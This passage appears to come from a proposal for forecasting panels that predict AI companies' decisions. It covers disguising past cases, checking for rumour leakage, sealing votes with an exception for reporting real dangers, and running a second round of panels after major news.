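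Past decisions would be easier to study, but players may know how they ended. Green discarded the answers of anyone who recognised a disguised conflict, and nobody recognised his three later ones. Disguises would hardly work with people who follow AI, because they would quickly recognise GPT-2. A pending decision has no known ending, but a player may have heard a rumour from a friend at the company. The organiser should ask players about rumours after the vote and check whether the result changes when panels with a player who heard one are excluded.

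Keeping the votes sealed until the company acts stops them from influencing its decision. The one exception should be that the organiser tells the company at once if a panel notices a real danger, such as a safeguard that anyone could get around. The rules should say beforehand that such a case will be reported separately and left out of the main score, so that nobody can later use the exception to excuse a wrong forecast.

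News can also make a sealed forecast out of date, as the government's action against Anthropic could have done in June 2026. The organiser can hold a second round of panels shortly before the expected decision, using a dossier updated with the latest events, and score the rounds separately. If the second round is much more accurate, the exercise may forecast well a few days ahead but not early enough for a company that needs to plan months ahead.
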